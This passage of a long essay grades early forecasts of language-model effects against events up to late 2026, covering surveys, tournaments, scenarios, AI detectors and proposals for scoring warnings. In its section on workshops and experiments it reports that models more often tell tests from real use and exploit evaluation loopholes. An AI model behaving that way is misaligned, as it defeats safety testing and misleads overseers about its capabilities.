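| AI makes propaganda much more powerful | Partly right | Chatbots can change minds in experiments, but known campaigns have had trouble reaching people |
| By 2026, rival systems of censorship and propaganda divide the internet into territories | Cannot be scored | Nobody has measured such a division |
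| By 2026, AI has not made the world economy grow faster | Right | World output grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual rate |

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast about chatbot users is the most impressive. He expected most conversations to be requests for practical help, but also expected many people to come to treat chatbots as friends. Hardly anyone outside the field had used a language model at the time, so he wasn't simply extending a trend. The forecast also connected a capability with a change in people's habits, unlike the contest and tournament questions about test scores.

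He was less accurate about how events would unfold. He predicted a boom in 2023, a disappointing 2024 and a revival in 2026, but use of ChatGPT kept growing throughout. Although he expected unusually fast progress overall, he predicted that AI would play Diplomacy well about three years later than it did.

The essay's forecast about propaganda goes further than those of OpenAI, CSET or the 2021 workshop. Kokotajlo expected propagandists to measure their audience's reactions and use them to train better persuaders. The British persuasion experiments later showed that such training works, but none of the influence operations that OpenAI has exposed is known to have used it. He also expected most people to confine themselves to one of four parts of the internet, dominated by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin respectively. Like the Michigan group's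 forecast about shared facts, this one didn't specify a measure, and some of the divisions already existed in 2021.

People still discuss the essay largely because so much of it came true. Other writers published scenarios that readers have forgotten, so the essay's accuracy doesn't show how well scenario-writing usually works.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A wider sample of opinion comes from surveys that Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, began in 2016. She asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023, using the year by which researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

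The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. They predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and correctly predicted 2023 for an AI that could write a high-school history essay. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 did much worse on the same questions. By the time Alexander graded their forecasts, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than they expected. Three of the nine had happened before the survey, including an AI that could beat professional poker players. ChatGPT reached five others about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

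Alexander suggested that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. Someone who always says "about seven years" would be accurate only for an event about that far away, and would badly misjudge one three months away.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2061 but to automate every occupation only by 2138, although Grace had meant these as two versions of the same question.

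ChatGPT led AI researchers to expect advanced AI sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their expected date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, after barely changing between 2016 and 2022. The date for automating every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116. The later survey drew on more conferences and journals, but the questions were similar and the shift was large. The answers to these two nearly identical questions were still 69 years apart, which suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

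Researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal by 2066. Those she surveyed in 2022 expected it by 2037.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems reached that level in 2026, having matched the best high-school students at the Olympiad only in July 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. This conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

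To measure the wider change, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

A problem may be listed as open only because nobody has noticed its solution, so lists of solved problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that people had solved some of these years earlier. This is much less of a concern for the 100 most discussed problems, because many mathematicians follow them.

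One of Erdős's problems shows what such a result involves. The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the spacing shrinks to a fifth of a unit, each has 12. Four lie along the grid's lines, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6*n* pairs. Finer grids can give still more pairs, but the improvement is very slow.

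In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better than this. More precisely, for any fixed number *δ* above zero, however small, the number of pairs should stay below

*n*^(1+*δ*)

once *n* is large enough. To disprove this, someone had to find a *δ* and a way of arranging ever larger sets of points that keeps exceeding the limit. OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

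djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's share is lower than one might expect, because a machine's ability to try many possibilities seems more useful for finding a counterexample than for producing a general proof.

The largest single release had a similar share. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI solutions to 372 open problems, 78 of them counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were complete solutions and another 27% settled special cases. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI included a full proof that the program Lean can check step by step. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research mathematics.

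OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, including them raises the cost about 11-fold, to between $1,100 and $11,000 per result, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

The October proofs also complicate the old description of language models as machines that recombine text. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick, replacing a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing else in common, and called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had in a sense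 recombined old work, but mathematicians often make discoveries by applying a known method where nobody had thought to try it. The description could therefore be accurate and still lead forecasters to expect far too little of the models.

### An attack on a digital signature scheme

AI has also produced results outside pure mathematics. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Future quantum computers could break many of today's signature schemes, so the United States has been choosing replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review.

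In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work an attacker must do. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of more than 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's report.

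The model worked for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and needed some direction. Willison (2026) quoted a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work that included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk. None of the impact forecasts from 2019 to 2022 described anything like a language model changing a decision about security by discovering something that experts had missed.

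### Which way the errors ran

Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 about language, programming and mathematics were nearly all too low. The errors on other subjects were more mixed. Steinhardt's forecasters expected slightly too much progress on recognizing altered pictures. Researchers in 2016 thought AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and fold laundry as well as people by about 2021. AI had done neither when Alexander graded their answers in 2023.

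Forecasts for a broader set of AI questions have not been consistently too high or too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, pooled the questions from AI tournaments on Metaculus. It found that results did not cluster at the high end of forecasters' ranges, as they would if forecasters habitually expected too little. More recently, forecasts for 2025 collected in a survey were close on most tests but too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

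AI progress in mathematics and software then surprised people again. In January 2026 Cotra predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March her forecast looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that the wave of new theorems had seemed to refute this prediction too, though on closer reading the wording left some room for doubt. Cotra had written about the forecasting errors of 2021 and 2022 and was trying to avoid them.

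The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the low forecasts for language models. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

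Aaronson explained why he had failed to foresee the AI boom. He had seen no reliable trend that pointed to human-level AI by a particular date, and thought it was careful to stay very uncertain. In practice, he demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who expected little change. The forecasters who saw almost no chance of models scoring above 20% on MATH within a year may have made a similar mistake, since few people had tried to improve the score and nobody knew how hard it would be.

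### The same forecasters on economic and social effects

These forecasts provide little evidence for the common suspicion that experts overestimate AI's effects on society while underestimating its abilities, because few forecasters predicted both. Steinhardt's contest had no questions about social effects. The tournament had questions about the economy, but they covered a very long period. Superforecasters gave a chance of less than 3% that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Five AI experts gave 25%, but when the institute asked 23 AI experts after the tournament, the typical answer was 5%. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades unless such growth comes early.

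Kokotajlo is the main exception. He may have overestimated how far AI would divide people's sources of information, but he underestimated how quickly chatbots would spread and correctly predicted that economic growth would not speed up by 2026.

Even the mathematical results have had few practical effects so far. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct applications for OpenAI's October results. One result was a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that computers use to process sound and images, but he did not expect anyone to put it to practical use soon. He had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually be useful, once mathematicians had understood them.

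## How the forecasting methods compare, and their use for frontier AI

Many researchers who study the effects of new technologies say that their approach, anticipatory governance, is different from the predicting that people do in contests and tournaments. The approach took shape in the early 2000s around nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms.

### Anticipation and prediction

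David Guston, who worked at a centre for nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, wrote in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) that "anticipation" in anticipatory governance does not mean the same as "predict", "expect" or "foresee". He traced the word to the Latin for taking hold of something beforehand. His later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, describes a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

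The centre combined three activities. In foresight, researchers write several plausible futures for people to discuss, instead of choosing the most likely one. In engagement, members of the public debate the technology, as they did at a 2008 citizens' forum in six places across the United States. In integration, social scientists work alongside engineers in the laboratory. According to Guston, *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) argued that the three activities cannot be done separately.

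By this standard, a scenario can succeed without coming true. Participants in one of the centre's workshops imagined futures for a tabletop device that would scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared. The engineers changed the focus of their research afterwards, an effect that a Brier score doesn't measure.

The Michigan group works in the same tradition, but it did make predictions. Okerlund and colleagues defined the analogical case study as "a methodology for predicting the impact of emerging technologies". In their headings, they predicted that language models "will destabilize institutional authority" and "will hurt open access movements". Parthasarathy (2024) wrote in *Using historical cases to shape public and policy discussion about emerging technologies* that the group had been "able to accurately predict many of the impacts" of the technologies it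 studied.

Of 27 claims by the group about science, publishing, education and shared facts, 3 were right, 8 were partly right and 4 were wrong. The other 12 cannot be scored. "Many" is therefore fair if it includes claims that were partly right, but "accurately" is generous. Parthasarathy was also referring to the group's work on facial recognition, vaccine hesitancy and small nuclear reactors, which these figures don't cover.

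Forecasters who only want to explore possible futures may find that policymakers treat their work as prediction anyway. Muiderman studied planning for sustainability around the world and found that most practitioners mixed several ways of thinking about the future, but the resulting policies were still technocratic and oriented towards prediction. Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, took anticipatory governance to mean preparing based on knowledge about what may come, and questioned whether responsible innovation needs it.

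### Verdicts by method

The table counts verdicts on 63 claims made in words between 2019 and 2022. It leaves out the contest and the tournament, whose forecasters gave numbers.

| Method | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical case study (Michigan, 2022) | 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Expert workshop (influence operations, 2021) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Monitoring possible misusers (OpenAI, 2019 and 2020) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
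| Experiments with the current model (CSET and OpenAI) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| List of possible uses (OpenAI, February 2019) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Dated scenario (Kokotajlo, 2021) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The sample is small, and the forecasts were chosen because they were well known. Most rows depend on one or two documents, so a row may reflect its authors or their subject more than their method. The Michigan group has the most errors partly because it made the most claims. OpenAI's list does well partly because the test was whether people used language models in each listed way, which is more than OpenAI had predicted.

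Sorting the same record by type of claim is more informative.

| Method | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical case study | At least partly right on 11 of 15 scorable claims | Rarely stated | No dates | Often different from the one given |
| Expert workshop | At least partly right on all 5 | None stated | No dates | Cheaper writing, as forecast |
| Monitoring | At least partly right on all 5 | None stated | Right that misuse was not immediate | Better reliability, as forecast |
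| Experiments | At least partly right on all 3 | Measured for one model only | No dates | Partly wrong about why detectors fail |
| List of possible uses | Right on 5 of 6 | None stated | No dates | None given |
| Contest and tournament | Right that scores would rise | Far too small for language and mathematics | Too late | Not asked |
| Dated scenario | At least partly right on 6 of 7 | Right about the number of chatbot users | Right about 2022 and 2026, wrong about 2024 | No known propagandist trained models as forecast |

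Nearly all the successes are in the direction column, and direction was the easiest thing to forecast. Few scientists, students or propagandists used language models in early 2022, so use could hardly fall. Someone who knew only that cheap, convenient software tends to spread could have predicted that people would use these models for any task that involves writing. That prediction would have been as accurate as the Michigan group's on polishing English and more accurate on translation.

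Claims that went beyond the rule deserve more credit. OpenAI identified reliability as the missing condition for misuse, and Kokotajlo gave both a number of users and a year. Forecasters who gave numbers were often badly wrong, but their errors were visible within a year, so they could correct them and learn faster than they could from a forecast that said "eventually". Steinhardt's second set of estimates, for example, was much better than the contest's first.

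### How the Michigan group chose its cases

Analogical case studies are older than the Michigan report. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) proposed them as one of four linked activities, along with mapping laboratory research, tracking public attitudes, and discussing possible effects with the public. They warned against simple extrapolation from old cases, because each case has its own circumstances, and wanted researchers to use them to decide what to look for in the new one.

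Their own example shows why. They imagined artificial cells that could deliver drugs or clean up pollution. Comparing these cells with artificial organs and other implants suggests a medical technology that patients would welcome. Comparing them with genetically modified organisms suggests that the public would accept medical uses more readily than agricultural ones. Both comparisons are reasonable, so the forecast depends largely on which one the forecaster chooses.

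The Michigan group began in May 2021 by training its team in the history and sociology of technology. The team read the small literature on language models and some speculative fiction about AI. It then looked for cases that resembled language models in function (such as other systems that process large amounts of data) or in expected effects (such as racial bias or heavy energy use). The members studied these cases, presented them to one another and looked for more until they were confident they had found every implication they could anticipate.

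Choosing cases by their effects can hide how uncommon those effects were. Suppose 100 past technologies resembled language models in some respect and 20 of them provoked resistance from workers. A researcher looking for examples of resistance will find some of the 20 and learn a lot about how it happens. But the researcher won't see the 80 technologies that met no resistance, and so can't tell that resistance was the exception. This may be why the group's forecasts described institutions in convincing detail but used "will" too often.

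The group also did less of the laboratory mapping that Guston and Sarewitz had recommended. It described who was building language models and who funded them, but paid less attention to what the developers were trying to build next. One firm, Ought, was already working on a tool for searching scientific papers. A few interviews with such developers might have cast doubt on the forecast that scientists would get answers without sources.

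People now compare frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and medicines when they argue about how to regulate it. The Michigan record suggests three precautions for such comparisons: looking for similar technologies that did not have the feared effect, working out what a rival analogy would predict, and asking developers which current faults they expect to fix.

### From plagiarism software to AI detectors

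Much of Okerlund and colleagues' comparison with plagiarism software worked. They expected language models to restart the contest between Turnitin and the services that help students evade it.

| Feature | Plagiarism software | AI detectors | Did it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for students who cheat | Websites and paid essay writers | Chatbots | Yes |
| Tools for instructors | Turnitin's text matching | Detection added to the same products | Yes |
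| Evasion | Advice on avoiding a match | "Humanizers" that reword text | Yes |
| Who profits | Companies on both sides | The same, plus firms that check scores for worried students | Yes, and further |
| Evidence | A matching text that anyone can read | A score | No |
| Effect of time | The collection of texts grows | New models can make the detector out of date | No |
| Universities' response | Wide adoption | Wide adoption, then some withdrawals | Partly |

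The contest between AI detection and evasion unfolded in the expected order. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) reports that Turnitin released its first AI detection tools in February 2023, a tool against paraphrasing software in July 2024, and one against humanizers in August 2025. Turnitin said humanizers had shifted students' focus from using AI to "actively concealing it", according to Campus Technology's *New Turnitin Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025).

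The market grew beyond the forecast that companies would sell tools to both sides. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) describes a trade in checking students' AI detection scores before they hand in their work. Some universities set a score above which disciplinary action may follow, so even students who wrote every word themselves have a reason to pay for a check.

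The analogy failed because the two tools produce different kinds of evidence. When Turnitin finds copied text, an instructor can open the source and check whether the passages match. An AI detector gives a score, with no original to compare. Rereading the essay doesn't settle whether AI wrote it either. Washington State University (2026) told its instructors that even experts who use AI regularly can mistake human writing for AI writing at least 4% of the time, so suspicion alone is not enough to find a student responsible.

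A collection of old essays becomes more useful as it grows. But according to guidance from the University of Kentucky, AI detectors can lose accuracy whenever a company releases or updates a model, often within a single semester. The university also stresses that detectors do something very different from software that checks for similar text.

In 2022, someone could have noticed the difference in evidence by asking what an instructor would show a disciplinary board. The group's analogy covered the motives of students, instructors and companies, which hardly changed, but the group assumed that the new software would produce the same kind of proof.

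A different analogy, with pocket calculators, would have suggested changing the assignment instead of policing the tool. When calculators became cheap, mathematics teachers could allow them in some examinations, ban them in others and ask for working as well as answers. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, recommends something similar, arguing that universities use detectors to fix, at the disciplinary stage, a problem they should have addressed when they designed the assessment.

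### Workshops, monitoring and experiments

The 2021 workshop's conclusions came out 15 months after it was held. The participants knew how propagandists work, which helps explain why their forecasts about costs and output did well. They said less about audiences. Campaigns produced more text, as forecast, but usually struggled to get anyone to read it. A workshop's forecasts are likely to share its participants' blind spots, and a published consensus hides how far they disagreed.

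The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which is much larger. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues wrote it for policymakers facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

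The report describes three plausible paths for AI between 2026 and 2030: progress could slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. Almost any outcome fits one of these, but scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute make the report more specific. Its experts could also each write down a probability for every path before the group discusses the paths. Readers would then see how much the experts disagree, and someone could score the probabilities in 2030.

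Monitoring depends less on imagination. OpenAI's staff watched forums for misuse of GPT-2, found none and sensibly became less worried about unskilled attackers. The most common mistake with this method is to assume that the people investigators can observe resemble those they can't. Monitoring is also a weak guide to future misuse, because a year with little detected misuse may only mean that the models are not yet good enough.

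Laboratories now publish regular reports on the misuse they find, and these have the same weakness. They could address part of it by comparing lists with independent investigators, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one investigator finds *a* operations, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose a laboratory finds 40 misuse operations and an outside group finds 30, 12 of which the laboratory also found. The outside group found 30% of the laboratory's operations, so its 30 are probably about 30% of the total, which would be about 100. This method works only if the two search independently. Investigators often share tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Still, estimating the total every year would be a better way to tell whether misuse is growing than listing known operations.

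Researchers can also forecast misuse by attempting it themselves in experiments. This method gave CSET the clearest capability forecast of 2021, but a test covers only one model at one time, and later chatbots did not need the human editors that CSET had used. OpenAI made a related mistake when it found that generated text got harder to detect across four sizes of GPT-2 and expected the trend to continue.

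Companies now test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than it was for GPT-3. Testers could learn more by predicting the next model's result before they run the test. They could also state what they expect to happen outside the laboratory if a model exceeds a certain score, which CSET's researchers declined to do.

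### Lists of risks

Other researchers collected risks from existing studies. The best-known example is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It covers the environmental harm of large models, the biases in their training text, and text collections too large for even the developers to know what is in them. Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. According to Gebru's account in the Michigan report, Google tried to stop her from releasing the paper without major revisions and then fired her.

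Many of the paper's claims were about the present. In 2021, anyone could estimate how much electricity training used or test a model for bias, so those claims were findings more than forecasts. The Michigan group used the paper as a source for several of its own predictions.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a broader list in 2021. Their 2022 version sorted 21 risks into six areas and separated risks researchers had already observed from those they only anticipated. This separation makes a list much easier to check. If researchers later observe an anticipated risk, the forecast was right, and the date of the observation shows how much warning it gave.

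A list of possible harms without probabilities can hardly be wrong about what it includes, but it can omit harms that later occur, as OpenAI's 2019 list omitted cheating by students. It can also be too long to be useful. A list of 200 possible harms might include 20 of the 25 that later occur, or 80%, but only one in ten of its warnings would have come true. A regulator with time to address only five would have no way to choose among them.

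Companies' safety frameworks for frontier AI partly serve the same purpose. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. These companies could use Weidinger's distinction to report each year which risks had changed category. They could also record harms that no framework had mentioned. A growing number of those would suggest that the lists of risks were incomplete.

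### Panels and scenarios

Tournaments produced the most precise forecasts of 2021 and 2022 and some of the largest errors. The forecasters relied heavily on past rates of progress, so they forecast poorly when progress suddenly accelerated. They also mostly answered questions about test scores, because those questions are easier to write and settle than questions about how scientists will work.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about AI in science. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. An Anthropic employee proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's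 Claude models in November 2026, as djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. AI had therefore helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem, so an expert who had given this a 10% chance by the end of 2026 would score 0.81.

The panel has also forecast AI's overall impact on society by 2040. It first answered this question in the summer of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported new answers in June 2026. Panelists also forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answers, assuming it happens this century, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Steinhardt's contest had also left out economic effects, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) covered in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

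Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but asking the same question repeatedly allows an earlier check. A consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later, because otherwise they already have a reason to change it. Upward and downward revisions should therefore roughly balance over many rounds. If the panel's estimates move in the same direction every time, its members are probably reacting too slowly to news. The test works best for the probability of an event by a fixed date, so the panel should ask for that as well as for a typical year for the event.

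The wording of questions can still mislead. One question asked the panel to predict what share of its members would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An answer of 25% for rapid progress predicts that a quarter of the panel will choose that description, not that rapid progress has a one-in-four chance. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in *Introducing LEAP* and revised the report after readers pointed out the mistake.

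Dated scenarios cover effects more naturally, because a story has to include what people do with the technology. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did this well but got the order of events partly wrong. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over most of the work of AI research during 2027. Its most important events are still in the future, so only its opening can be graded in 2026.

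The record of the 2021 essay suggests grading each event separately, because a scenario can be right about the outcome but wrong about the events leading to it. Vivid details shouldn't earn extra credit. Graders also have to decide which version of a forecast counts. FutureSearch reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it lets supporters and critics each quote the version they prefer.

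One solution is to average the Brier score over every day the question was open. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance for half the period, 10% for a quarter and 30% for the last quarter, and it doesn't happen. The score is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.25 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.105

The 10% forecast scores 0.01 and the 40% forecast scores 0.16, so an admirer could quote only the first and a critic only the second.

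The event also needs a definition that somebody can check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises a model that predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is clear, but no company is likely to face that choice, so a scorer would have to guess what it would have done. A question about how many software engineers the company employs on a given date would be less interesting but much easier to settle.

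### Which recommendations people followed

Accuracy is only part of what makes a forecast useful. Guston and Sarewitz pointed out that nobody can predict individual hurricanes far in advance, yet building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. Several of the early forecasters also gave advice, and by late 2026 some of it had become normal practice.

| Advice | What happened | In time? |
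|---|---|---|
| Combine detectors' scores with other evidence (OpenAI, 2019) | Washington State University told instructors in 2026 that suspicion alone is not enough | No, students had already faced hearings based only on a score |
| Agree on how authors should document their use of models (Michigan, 2022) | Journals and conferences made rules from 2023 | Slightly late, after papers had listed ChatGPT as an author |
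| Disclose machine reviews and don't rely on them completely (Michigan, 2022) | The AAAI conference labelled its AI reviews and kept human reviewers | Yes for official use, but many reviewers were already using models secretly |
| Let authors keep their work out of training text (Michigan, 2022) | Wiley and Taylor & Francis licensed work without telling its authors | No |
| Have the US government evaluate and approve models (Michigan, 2022) | Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, as Bengio and colleagues reported | No |

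Institutions mostly acted after a problem became visible. Publishers wrote their authorship rules when papers began listing ChatGPT as an author, and would probably have done so without the Michigan report. Parthasarathy wrote that the group had succeeded in "shaping research, advocacy, and policy agendas" on language models. It may have, but the adoption of a similar rule doesn't prove it. A rule that cites the report would be better evidence, as would an official's account of changing a decision because of it.

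OpenAI's advice took the longest to be put into practice. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues suggested that education might need records of how a text was written. In May 2025, Turnitin introduced Clarity, a controlled environment in which students write their assignments. For two of the years in between, universities had AI detectors but often no record of the writing process to check the results against.

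The advice that institutions took up was mostly cheap, which is probably no accident. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *s* the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and *C* the precaution's cost. The precaution is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

If a harm would cause a $1 million loss and a precaution would prevent half of it, spending $20,000 on the precaution makes sense when the harm has more than a 4% chance of happening. Spending $300,000 makes sense only above 60%. A vague warning can justify a disclosure rule but not a national system for approving models, because an official can't tell whether "could" means 5% or 70%. Forecasters who want expensive action therefore have the most reason to give a probability.

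### Rewriting a warning as a forecast

Many warnings about frontier AI are still as vague as those of 2019. Bengio and colleagues, for example, write that because safety tests have become less reliable, "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". The concern is reasonable, but the sentence would remain true if this never happened. A version that someone could score might read:

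*By 31 December 2028, at least one of the 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 will restrict or withdraw a publicly available model because of a dangerous capability that its tests before release had missed. Probability: 30%.*

The 30% is an example, and each forecaster would give a different figure. The rewritten sentence names the companies, the event and the deadline. It also names the cause, so a company that withdrew a model to save money would not count. If the event happens, the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, the forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

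Companies may keep quiet about their mistakes, so the forecast could also count a finding from a government testing institute named in advance. It should define "dangerous capability" by the thresholds in each company's own framework, using the version in force when the company released the model. Otherwise a company could keep the event from counting by raising its threshold after the release.

Asking how many such cases will occur would add a forecast of size. A forecaster might give a 70% chance to none, 20% to one or two, and 10% to three or more. The Brier score extends to this by adding up the squared gaps for all the options:

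(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *o*₃)²

Here *o* is 1 for the option that happens and 0 for the others, so the total runs from 0 to 2. If no case occurs, this forecaster scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If one or two occur, the score is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14. Someone who gave each option a one-in-three chance would score 0.67 whatever happened.
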